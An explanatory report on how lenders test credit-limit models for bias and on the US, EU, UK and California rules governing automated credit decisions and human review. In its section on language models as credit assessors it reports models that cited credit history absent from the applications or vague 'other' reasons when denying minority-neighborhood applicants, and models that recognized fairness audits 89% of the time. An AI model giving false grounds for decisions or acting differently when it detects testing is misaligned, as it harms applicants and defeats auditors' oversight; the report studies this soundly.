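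A bank can look for proxies by training a second model to predict a protected trait from the first model's inputs. If the predictions are much better than chance, the inputs contain information about the trait, and removing them one at a time shows which reveal it most. This gets harder with more inputs, because several that look harmless separately can identify a group when combined. According to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), examiners found auto lenders whose models sometimes used more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had no process for adequately reviewing inputs for fair lending risks before selecting them, and they kept any that seemed to improve accuracy without measuring how much.

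Dropping every proxy isn't practical. Income, for example, is related to sex but also affects whether someone can pay. It is more useful to compare how much an input adds to the model's accuracy with how much it adds to the gap between groups.

### Testing without knowing who is who

To measure a gap, the bank needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and often it doesn't. American lending law has discouraged companies from collecting credit data and demographic data together, as Blascak and Tranfaglia (2026) note in *Decomposing Gender Differences in Bankcard Credit Limits*. In 2025 workshops with banks and insurers, the French supervisor found that most collect only gender, age and place of residence for most purposes.

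Lenders therefore estimate the missing traits. A first name usually indicates sex. For race, a common method combines surname and address:

Weight for a group = s × n / p

Here s is the group's share of people with the applicant's surname, n is its share of the neighborhood's population, and p is its share of the country's population. Dividing each group's weight by the sum of the weights gives the probability that the applicant belongs to that group.

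In a hypothetical country that is 80% White and 20% Black, 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, while the applicant's neighborhood is 60% Black and 40% White. Each race's weight is its share of people with the surname times its share of the neighborhood, divided by its share of the country. The weight is 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.3 for White, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.3), or 80%.

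Such estimates tend to make gaps look smaller. Suppose the average limit is $5,000 for White customers and $4,000 for Black customers. If 20% of the people the bank classes as Black are White, and 10% of those it classes as White are Black, it will measure averages of $4,900 for White customers and $4,200 for Black customers, a gap of $700 instead of $1,000.

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) shows this on a large scale. The researchers linked credit records for more than 25 million people to census and tax data, so they had each person's recorded race. In 2020, the average credit score was 719 for White adults and 621 for Black adults. Studies that inferred race from ZIP codes had found smaller gaps, and the gap in the linked data also shrank when the researchers grouped people by area. Using surnames as well as location to infer race should reduce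 the error but won't remove it.

The estimate may also exaggerate the gap if the model gives lower limits in mostly Black neighborhoods, because the people the bank classes as Black are then largely the people who get lower limits. If a bank can ask a sample of customers to state their race voluntarily, it could check its estimates against the answers, though the people who reply may not be typical.

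### Three measures of approval

With groups assigned, most lenders start with who gets approved. The simplest measure is the approval-rate ratio, also called the impact ratio:

Approval-rate ratio = approval rate of the disadvantaged group / approval rate of the favored group

It ignores whether the applicants would have repaid. The gap in true-positive rates considers only those who would:

True-positive rate = creditworthy applicants approved / all creditworthy applicants

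Gap = true-positive rate of the favored group − true-positive rate of the disadvantaged group

Calibration by group asks whether a score means the same thing for everyone. If D is 1 for a person who defaults and 0 otherwise, then for every score s:

Probability (D = 1, given score s and group A) = Probability (D = 1, given score s and group B)

Chhun and colleagues show how these measures conflict, using two groups of 100 applicants each. In group A, 80 would repay, compared with 50 in group B. Because they have only approvals and refusals, they check a simpler version of calibration, which is whether people given the same decision repay equally often in both groups. The table covers approved applicants.

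| What the bank equalizes | Approved in A and B | Approval-rate ratio | True-positive rates in A and B | Share of approved who repay in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | 60 and 60 | 1.00 | 75% and 100% | 100% and 83% |
| Error rates | 74 and 50 | 0.68 | 90% and 90% | 97% and 90% |
| Reliability of decisions | 80 and 40 | 0.50 | 95% and 76% | 95% and 95% |

When groups repay at different rates, no realistic model can meet all of these standards, because a model can have both equal error rates and equal reliability only if it predicts perfectly. American credit scores show this conflict. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, Bakker and colleagues found that 61% of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of White borrowers. By calibration, the score is therefore too high for Black borrowers. But among people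 with no such delinquency in those four years, Black borrowers' scores had averaged 71 points lower than White borrowers' scores, so by that standard they are too low.

The bank has to decide which error matters more. If true-positive rates are unequal, one group's sound applicants are missing out on credit. Poor calibration means one group is getting credit it is less able to repay. This matters more for a limit than for a yes-or-no decision, because a large limit can do more damage. The bank should report all three measures and set its priorities before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose whichever measure the model passes. Chhun and colleagues argue that senior management, not data scientists, should make this choice.

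Americans often use the four-fifths rule, which treats an approval-rate ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The threshold is a convention with no firm scientific basis. If a lender approves 96% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.83 and the lender passes, even though it refuses the second group five times as often. A weakness of the true-positive rate is that it depends on how refused applicants would have behaved, which the bank can only estimate because of selective labels.

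### Equal approvals, unequal limits

All of these measures can miss bias in the size of the limit. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and approves 600 in both, so the approval-rate ratio is 1. Suppose also that creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in each group and that the default score is well calibrated. The average limit for approved customers could still be $5,000 in group A and $4,000 in group B.

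Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, criticize fairness studies for often treating the loan amount, length and interest rate as facts about the borrower, when the lender chose them. Those terms can also affect whether the borrower repays. The researchers examined four widely used loan datasets and found potential disparities in the terms.

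To find out where the $1,000 comes from, the bank can fit a regression to group A's limits. Suppose it finds:

Limit = $500 + $60 × income in thousands + $150 × years of credit history

Customers in group A earn $50,000 on average and have an average of ten years of history, which gives an average limit of $5,000. Customers in group B average $45,000 and eight years. Group A's formula would give them an average limit of $4,400, but their actual average is $4,000.

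| Source of the gap | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income in group B | $60 × (50 − 45) | $300 |
| Shorter credit history in group B | $150 × (10 − 8) | $300 |
| Not explained by either | $4,400 − $4,000 | $400 |
| Total | $5,000 − $4,000 | $1,000 |

Economists call this a Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition and have long used it to study pay gaps. Majumdar and colleagues draw a similar, causal distinction. Their "direct" disparity is how much a person's credit terms would change if they belonged to the other group but kept the same income and history. Their "total" disparity also lets income and history change as a result. If group membership caused the differences in income and history, and the groups did not differ in any other relevant way, the direct disparity in this example would be $400 and the total would be $1,000.

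The $400 gap does not by itself prove discrimination, because group B may have more existing debt, which the regression left out. Unlike outside researchers, the bank owns the model and can test this by changing one input at a time. Suppose it gives group B's customers the same existing debts as similar customers in group A, and the gap shrinks by $250. It then gives them the same mix of postcodes, and the other $150 disappears. The bank has found both sources of the gap, and must now determine whether postcode predicts repayment well enough to justify the $150.

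The explained $600 needs examination too. Lower income is a reasonable ground for a lower limit, even if unfair wages caused it, since it affects what a customer can pay. A short credit history is a more doubtful ground, because a person may have one because earlier lenders refused them or the family's accounts were in a spouse's name. The bank can compare repayment to test whether each year of history should add $150 to the limit. If customers in group B with eight years of history repay as reliably as customers in group A with ten, at similar incomes and limits, the $300 reduction has no basis in risk, even though it counts as explained in the regression.

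### Where in the distribution the gap lies

A gap in average limits doesn't show which customers are affected. The same $1,000 gap would appear if the bottom nine-tenths of each group averaged about $3,900, while the top tenth averaged $15,000 in group A and $5,000 in group B. Most customers would then receive equal treatment, and the bank would need to fix its rule for large limits. The bank can detect this pattern by comparing the groups at each tenth of the distribution.

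Actual card limits follow a milder version of this pattern. Blascak and Tranfaglia studied about a million Americans who took out a mortgage alone between 2004 and 2014. With age, location, income, credit score and other characteristics held constant, men's total card limits averaged about $1,300 more than women's, or 4.5% of the male average. But at the median and below, women's limits were about $100 to $300 higher. The average gap came mostly from people with very large limits. Around the 80th percentile, men's limits were higher by $2,000 or more.

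Differences in the recorded characteristics explained only 10% of the average gap, and 87% came from the same characteristics being associated with different limits for men and women. Some of that 87% could reflect differences in current income or employment, which the researchers could not see, rather than unequal treatment. They also measured the total limit on all of a person's cards, which reflects years of choices by both customers and banks, so the figures don't show whether women receive smaller first limits. The researchers think unequal treatment is an unlikely cause because card underwriting is now highly automated. This is a weak reason, since an automated model can use proxies for sex. Their data on mailed card offers are better evidence, because women received slightly fewer offers than men but with higher advertised limits.

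Sample size determines how small a gap the bank can detect. If limits typically vary by $4,000 around the average (the standard deviation), the margin of error on a gap between two groups of 100 customers is about $1,100 either way, so even the $1,000 gap could be due to chance. With 2,500 customers in each group, the margin falls to about $220. A bank that finds no significant gap in a small group should report the smallest gap it could have detected, as Chhun and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, readers will take the result as evidence that there is no gap, when the test may have been too weak to find one.

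Lenders should test combinations of traits, because a model may treat women fairly on average and still disadvantage women under 25. The institutions in the French workshops almost always tested one trait at a time. However, testing more groups raises the risk of false alarms. A lender that makes 20 comparisons of a perfectly fair model, at the usual 5% threshold, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Standard statistical corrections reduce this risk. Chhun and colleagues also advise retraining the model from several random starting points, because the same data and method can produce different amounts of bias.

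### Gaps that appear after the account opens

Small differences in later increases add up. Suppose everyone starts with a $2,000 limit, and each year the bank raises limits by 50% for 30% of customers in group A and 20% of customers in group B. After five years, the average limit is about $4,020 in group A and $3,220 in group B, even though a test of first limits would have found no difference between the groups.

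A low first limit can make a later increase less likely. A $1,200 balance is 24% of a $5,000 limit and 30% of a $4,000 limit, and using a larger share of a limit tends to lower a credit score. The model's inputs for two customers who behave identically can therefore differ a year later because the bank gave them different first limits.

The bank should run the same tests on its increase model, covering who gets an increase, how large it is, and what total limit results. But it should interpret the results differently, because issuers favor customers who carry debt, and many of those customers may be worse off with more credit. A group that receives more unrequested increases isn't necessarily better off. The bank can more easily tell whether increases help or harm a group if it separates requested increases from unrequested ones, and customers who carry a balance from those who don't.

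### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If the tests find a gap, the bank can look for another model that predicts about as well and treats the groups more equally. Such a model often exists, because many models can be equally accurate overall on the same data while making their mistakes on different people. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) calls this multiplicity.

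*An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that with a traditional scorecard, the search consists of adding and dropping variables. With machine learning, developers can also change the training data, add a penalty for unequal results to the training goal, or alter the scores afterward. Altering scores works even on a model the bank bought and cannot open, but it often means using different cutoffs for different groups, so two people with the same estimated risk get different answers because of their sex or race.

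One way to change the data is reweighing, which gives each past customer a weight during training:

Weight = share expected if group and repayment were unrelated / actual share

In the French example, 65% of all 200 applicants would repay. If repayment were unrelated to group, 65 people in group B would repay. The actual number is 50, so each of those 50 gets a weight of 1.3, and each of the 50 who would default gets a weight of 0.7. In the weighted data, both groups repay 65% of the time, so proxies for group membership are much less useful for predicting repayment.

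In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tried this on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. The accuracy measure is again AUC, the share of repayer-defaulter pairs that a model ranks correctly.

| Model | AUC | Approval-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no sensitive traits | 0.734 | 0.67 |
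| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After reweighing | 1.1 points lower | 0.85 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Alcarva defined the disadvantaged group by ethnicity and economic status together. If the lender approved 60% of everyone else, it would approve about 40% of this group at a ratio of 0.67, 35% at 0.58, and 51% at 0.85. The logistic model also approved creditworthy people in this group 16.5 percentage points less often than other creditworthy people, although it was not given the sensitive traits. The neural network was more accurate than the logistic model, but its results were less equal across the groups.

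Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict the group from the first model's output, and penalizes the first model when the prediction is correct. The debiased model was still more accurate than the plain logistic regression. Reweighing also reduced performance only slightly. A drop of 1.1 AUC points means the model wrongly ranks about 11 more pairs in every 1,000.

This is encouraging, but the data came from one lender, and the tests concerned approval, not the size of limits. Reweighing also trains the model as if the groups defaulted equally often. If they don't, the model may underestimate risk in the disadvantaged group, and a bank that uses it to set limits could lend those customers more than they can repay. After any such correction, the bank should check calibration by group again and make sure that narrowing the gap by sex hasn't widened the gap by age.

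CFPB examiners reached a similar conclusion after finding that Black and Hispanic applicants at card issuers had worse outcomes in both approval and pricing. The examiners used free, publicly available software to build alternatives to the issuers' models, and for most of the models they found one that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully with comparable accuracy. The CFPB published no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the reductions were or what "comparable" meant.

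Lenders differ on how well an alternative model must perform. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the original model's performance, some accept one within its margin of error, and some accept anything better than the model they used before. Alcarva's reweighing would meet the one-to-two-point standard. The law is also unclear on how similar an alternative must be, according to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024).

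If a bank tries 500 models on the same applicants and keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups, part of the improvement will be luck. The bank should measure that model's gap again on applicants whose data it didn't use to choose the model.

### Language models as credit assessors

Banks still rarely use language models for credit decisions on a large scale, but researchers have started to audit these models. They need different tests because a lender can change their behavior by rewording an instruction.

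In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. Each model assessed two versions of every application. Everything about the applicant stayed the same. One version kept the original neighborhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population, and the other used a mostly White neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with similar relative income.

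Three of the four models denied the original version significantly more often. The largest difference was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the White-neighborhood versions. Mistral-7B denied both versions almost equally often but gave different reasons. When it denied both versions of an application from these New York neighborhoods, it cited "other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the White-neighborhood versions. A customer can't correct or dispute "other", and comparing approval rates alone would not have revealed this problem. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often when denying applications from minority neighborhoods, although the applications contained no credit history.

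Telling the models to be fair did not reliably reduce the gap. An instruction to ignore neighborhood demographics cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points but slightly increased Qwen2.5-7B's. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to act as a fair lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1 points.

The experiment probably exaggerates the bias a bank would see. Each application stated the neighborhood's minority percentage, which a sensible lender would leave out. The applications also lacked credit scores, so the models had less information to use. Agarwal and colleagues also wrote their instructions in a format the models weren't trained on, which may have made the fairness instructions less effective.

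*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested larger models and found much less bias. The study sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models assessed job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in a name that suggested race and sex. Each model rated each file, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked it against others. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant demographic gap after correction for the number of tests.

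This doesn't contradict the mortgage audit, because the models were different and a name is a weaker signal than a stated minority percentage. It also isn't enough to clear the models for lending, because there were only 12 basic credit files and the lending ranking test was too imprecise to rule out a small penalty. The models also recognized obvious audits. When asked an open question about the purpose of a side-by-side comparison of identical files, they identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. In the less obvious rankings, the file listed first gained 0.11 places on average, about as much as any demographic effect.

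A bank should test a language model with the same instructions, form and mix of files it will use in practice, vary the order of the files, and compare the stated reasons as well as the limits. It can also test for bias that the decisions may not reveal. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a test that measures how strongly a model leans toward approval, separately for each band of credit scores. This could detect a bias too weak to change most answers but strong enough to affect applicants near the cutoff.

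### Testing the model and the reviewer together

Even careful tests rely on repayment records that may reflect unfair treatment. Suppose a bank used to charge group B higher interest, or offered payment holidays more readily to group A. More people in group B would have defaulted because of how the bank treated them. A model that learned from those defaults could pass a calibration test, because the test uses the same records. Repayment data alone won't reveal these differences in treatment, but the bank can look for them in its past interest rates, limits and collection practices.

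Tests also cover only the groups the bank thought to examine and could identify. Few lenders could test for religion or disability. The tests also leave out people who never apply. Chhun and colleagues give the extreme example of an insurer that accepts only men and can still show equal prices for men and women.

If a person will set the limit after seeing the model's suggestion, the bank also has to test that person's decisions. Suppose the model suggests an average of $4,500 for comparable customers in both groups, and reviewers then add $1,000 for 20% of customers in group A and 10% in group B. The final averages are $4,700 and $4,600, so the result is biased even though the model passed every test. Reviewers can also reduce bias, if they notice and correct low suggestions for group B. Testing the reviewers without the model wouldn't be enough, because even the fair models in the European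 experiment changed the professionals' average preference between men and women.

A bank could test the model and its reviewers together by giving the same files to the model alone, to reviewers without the model, and to reviewers who see its suggestion. Each file would have a twin that differs only in something that signals the customer's group, such as a first name or, if the bank hides names, an address. No reviewer would see both twins. Comparing the three sets of limits would show whether a gap between twins came from the model, the reviewers or the combination.

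Twins also make the test much cheaper because it needs fewer files. If the limits for two twins typically differ by about $1,000 for reasons unrelated to group, 1,600 pairs are enough to measure the average gap to within about $50. Comparing separate customers, whose limits vary by $4,000, would take about 49,000 in each group for the same precision. Having reviewers assess all 3,200 twin files both with and without the model's suggestion would cost about $43,000, at ten minutes a review and $40 an hour.

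Reviewers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so the bank should mix the invented twin files into their ordinary work, without letting them lead to real accounts. It should also give reviewers the same workload, screen and bonus rules they will have later. A reviewer who has half an hour for each file and no sales target may treat the twins alike, but still treat real customers differently when there are 48 applications to finish by the end of the day.

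## What the law asks of the lender and the human reviewer

No US federal law requires a person to review a credit limit before it takes effect. American law mainly covers what the lender must tell the customer and what counts as discrimination. European law gives customers a right to reach a person, and it can treat a decision as fully automated even when an employee has signed off on it.

### Reasons for a refusal or a cut

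The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require adverse action notices. A lender that refuses an application has 30 days to send a notice that either gives the specific main reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

The duty also covers a refused request for a higher limit and many limit cuts. But Regulation B exempts actions a lender takes because an account is inactive, delinquent or in default, and changes that affect substantially all of a class of accounts. An issuer therefore owes a reliable customer reasons if it cuts their limit from $8,000 to $2,000 because a model predicts trouble, but not if it cuts the limit on every account in a product line by a fifth. The duty usually doesn't cover a low first limit either, because most card applicants don't ask for a particular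 amount.

Regulation B's official commentary covers lenders that combine a score with human judgment. If the score alone leads to a refusal, the lender's stated reasons must come from the factors the model scored. If an applicant passes the score but an underwriter refuses, the reasons must come from what the underwriter reviewed. If a borderline score sends the case to an underwriter who then refuses, the reasons must come from both. A bank that refers borderline cases must therefore be able to explain both the model's part in a refusal and the reviewer's.

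Adding a person also changes which facts the bank may use. A statistically sound scoring system may give a 22-year-old fewer points than a 45-year-old, as long as it doesn't count age against anyone 62 or older. An underwriter may not lower the 22-year-old's limit because of age itself, and may consider age only where it bears on something relevant to repayment, such as how soon an applicant's income will fall at retirement.

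The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds rights that depend on where the information came from. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses someone after reviewing their rental history. If the lender got the record from a company that the Act treats as a credit bureau, it must name the company, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender asked the landlord directly, the applicant can only request the nature of the information. The same limit applies when an underwriter phones an employer about a gap in income. Customers therefore have a harder time checking the soft information that best justifies human review.

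### Disparate impact after July 21

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule on April 22, 2026, that removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The rule took effect on July 21. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, notes that the final version differed little from the bureau's November 2025 proposal.

Regulation B had recognized disparate impact, which it called the "effects test", since 1977. Under the old commentary, a lender could defend a neutral practice with unequal effects by showing that the practice met a legitimate business need that less unequal means could not reasonably meet as well. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for this test. It still prohibits disparate treatment, including the use of a neutral fact as a proxy when the lender intends to favor or disadvantage a protected group.

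In the earlier bias-testing example, a bank found that using postcodes lowered one group's average limit by $150. Until July, Regulation B gave the bank a strong reason to ask whether it needed postcodes to predict repayment. Now the bank violates the regulation only if it used postcodes intending to treat the groups differently. This leaves a large gap, because a machine learning model can find a proxy that nobody intended. According to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records used in underwriting can act as proxies.

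The bureau's main argument for the change is that Regulation B must match the wording of the Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, reasoning that antidiscrimination laws cover such claims when their text refers to the consequences of actions and not only to the mindset behind them. The housing law prohibits lenders and landlords from "otherwise" making a home unavailable because of race, a phrase about consequences that the credit law lacks.

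*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), argues against the change. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and the Senate report on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act pointed to that case as a model. Federal agencies jointly accepted disparate impact claims under the Act in 1994, and Congress later amended the Act without objecting. NCLC finds it hard to believe that regulators and courts misread the law for 50 years.

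The bureau has the stronger argument on wording, because the employment law also had a phrase about adverse effects that the Act lacks, but NCLC has the stronger one on history. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges must interpret the Act themselves and need not defer to the bureau, so a court could still accept a disparate impact claim.

In the April 2025 order behind the change, the White House argued that disparate impact liability pushes businesses to balance outcomes by race to avoid lawsuits. For example, a bank might narrow a gap by using different cutoffs for different races. But the old test required only alternatives that met the same business need, and a bank can often satisfy that test by changing which inputs it uses while keeping the same cutoff for everyone.

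The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in May, asking the federal court in Washington, D.C., to cancel the rule. It argues that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the bureau's analysis of costs and benefits was inadequate, and that the bureau's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. According to NCLC, the Alliance did not ask for temporary relief to stop the rule from taking effect in July. The bureau had allowed 32 days for comments and received more than 60,000.

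### What state law still covers

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims, but it covers mortgages and other home-related lending, so it is of little use to someone with a low card limit. State law matters more. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination statutes. New York's Department of Financial Services, which investigated the Apple Card, wrote to remind lenders that a disparate impact may violate the state's fair lending law.

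A card issuer that uses one limit model nationwide still has good reason to test it for disparate impact, because New York and California protect borrowers against it. A smaller lender in a state without such protection has less reason to test, and federal examiners may not push it to do so. Cooley reports that the OCC has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair lending exams.

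The July rule also changes the legal risk of adding a reviewer. A model that has learned an unintended bias may now comply with Regulation B, but a reviewer who makes exceptions for White customers but not for similar Black customers is still treating people differently because of race. A bank worried only about federal liability could therefore conclude that full automation is safer. That would hurt customers if the model were more biased than the reviewer.

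### New guidance on models

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their main guidance on model risk on April 17. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or harms customers because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the new version and withdrew the 2011 guidance.

Much of the old approach survives, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), another law firm's summary. Banks should still validate their models and subject them to "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed. They now have more freedom in how they do this. The agencies now consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion. Banks will not face supervisory criticism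 solely for ignoring the guidance.

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. A boosted-tree model that predicts default fits this definition, but a fixed set of rules with no statistical basis does not. Interviewees described the German traffic-light systems as rules of this kind. The agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. They called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and planned to ask the public for information about them.

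Because of this exclusion, the model guidance applies when a bank uses boosted trees to set limits, but not when it asks a language model to read the same application and suggest a limit, even though researchers have found that small changes in instructions can alter how such models treat borrowers. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, argues that banks' existing legal, audit and compliance functions must fill the gap. It suggests checking whether a bank can name the person, not just the committee, accountable for each AI agent in a critical process.

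The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Under that guidance, management had to control and track overrides, because frequent overrides can undermine a scoring system and reviewers can apply them unequally. Overrides are no less risky now, and the FDIC's manual for credit card examiners still covers them. But national banks have lost a document that dealt directly with how people use credit scores, and the new guidance covers models in general.

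### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

Some of the gap closed on November 4, when the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence". The agency announced it in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). According to a footnote in the framework, OCC (2026), the term covers the technologies the government previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it is not limited to machines far beyond human ability. The term follows an executive order from this fall. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a person reviewed and approved it.

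The framework explicitly covers credit decisions, but the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic AI than to ordinary models. A traditional scorecard therefore still falls mainly under the April guidance.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the framework's two forms of human control, which match the approver and the monitor described earlier. Human-in-the-loop generally means that a person reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, and human-on-the-loop means active monitoring by someone who can intervene. The appropriate level of involvement may depend on the consequences of a mistake, how independently the system acts, whether the bank can reverse the action, and the number of cases.

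The OCC gives more weight to the consequences of failure than to technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This suggests that a bank should keep tighter control over a program that can raise credit limits by itself than over one that suggests limits to an underwriter. It is harder to judge whether a limit change can be reversed. A bank can reverse an increase in seconds, but the customer may already have borrowed against it. If the bank cuts a limit by mistake, it can restore it, but the customer may have lost a mortgage in the meantime because the cut lowered their credit score.

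Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The wording is accordingly tentative. For example, control "could increase" with the consequences of failure. Banks will probably still read the framework closely because it shows what examiners may ask about.

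Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticized the OCC's framework on November 23 for not addressing the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, asked how a bank that cannot explain a denial can claim its processes are credible. His colleague Phillip Basil said the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

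The first criticism is only partly fair, because Regulation B already requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal and the framework leaves that duty in place. Basil's points are stronger. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework mentions boards, but only as bodies that "may" set an appetite for AI risk and name accountable executives. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a distinct risk, and banks do not have to define a separate appetite for it. A bank could reasonably be unsure whether the OCC wants its board to define one.

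A week earlier, Better Markets had also called for independent audits of lending models. Such audits would help customers more than another statement of principle, especially now that federal rules no longer recognize disparate impact.

### When a score becomes the decision in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A limit of €4,000 instead of €5,000 might not be significant enough, but a cut that removes most of someone's available credit probably would be.

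A lender may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorizes it, or if the customer explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the customer reach a person, give their own view and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it clearer that a contract can justify automation even when a person could have made the decision.

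For years, lenders could avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this option on December 7, 2023, in a case about Schufa, the German credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her Schufa score. When she asked how Schufa had calculated the score, the bureau gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

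The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The court reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted as the decision, customers could be left without an explanation. Schufa would not owe them one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

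The ruling does not prohibit advisory scores, but it makes their legal status depend on how the lender uses them. This test is sensible but hard to apply. The court gave no percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score. The case concerned scores from an outside bureau, but a bank that produces its own scores gains little from that distinction, because its own decision is solely automated if its employee has no real influence on it.

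The court said more about explanations on February 27, 2025, in a case described in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). An Austrian mobile operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that such a company must explain its real method clearly enough for the customer to see which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the calculation isn't enough. The court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

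For a credit limit, that could mean telling a customer that two more years of credit history would have raised the limit from €2,000 to €3,000. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model should have considered those two years. SmarterArticles cites German research that found the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong. A customer with a good explanation may still need a person who can question the model.

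### A right to human review

The EU's new consumer credit directive, 2023/2225, lets customers request human intervention in more cases than Article 22 does. They can request it whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, even if an employee took part in the original decision. The lender must explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, let the customer respond, and review both the assessment and the decision if the customer asks. These rules had to apply from November 20, 2026, the same date as the consent rules for limit increases.

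A lender that refuses an application must also tell the customer if it used automated processing, and how to contest the result. If the directive had applied to the Apple Card, a refused applicant could have insisted on discussing the file with the lender. Someone approved for a lower limit than they wanted would have had a weaker case, since the directive mostly covers the decision whether to grant credit. But the lender must reassess creditworthiness before significantly increasing a limit, so the right should matter for increases too.

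The EU's AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties before anyone complains. It classifies AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the lender must assign that work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act doesn't require them to approve every case, so a lender could comply by having them monitor the system.

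These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to December 2, 2027, so they do not yet bind lenders.

Making a model advisory does not take it outside the Act. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions, but the exemption does not cover any system that profiles people, which credit scoring does. It is less clear whether a plain logistic-regression scorecard counts as AI under the Act.

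### Britain and California

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed companies to automate most significant decisions without having to meet one of the narrow European exceptions. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The company must tell the customer about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a person to intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement".

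California's privacy regulator is more specific about what counts as human involvement. Its rules on automated decisions cover lending and apply to existing systems from January 1, 2027. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets these conditions, the business must generally notify customers, tell them how the system works, and let them opt out or appeal to a person.

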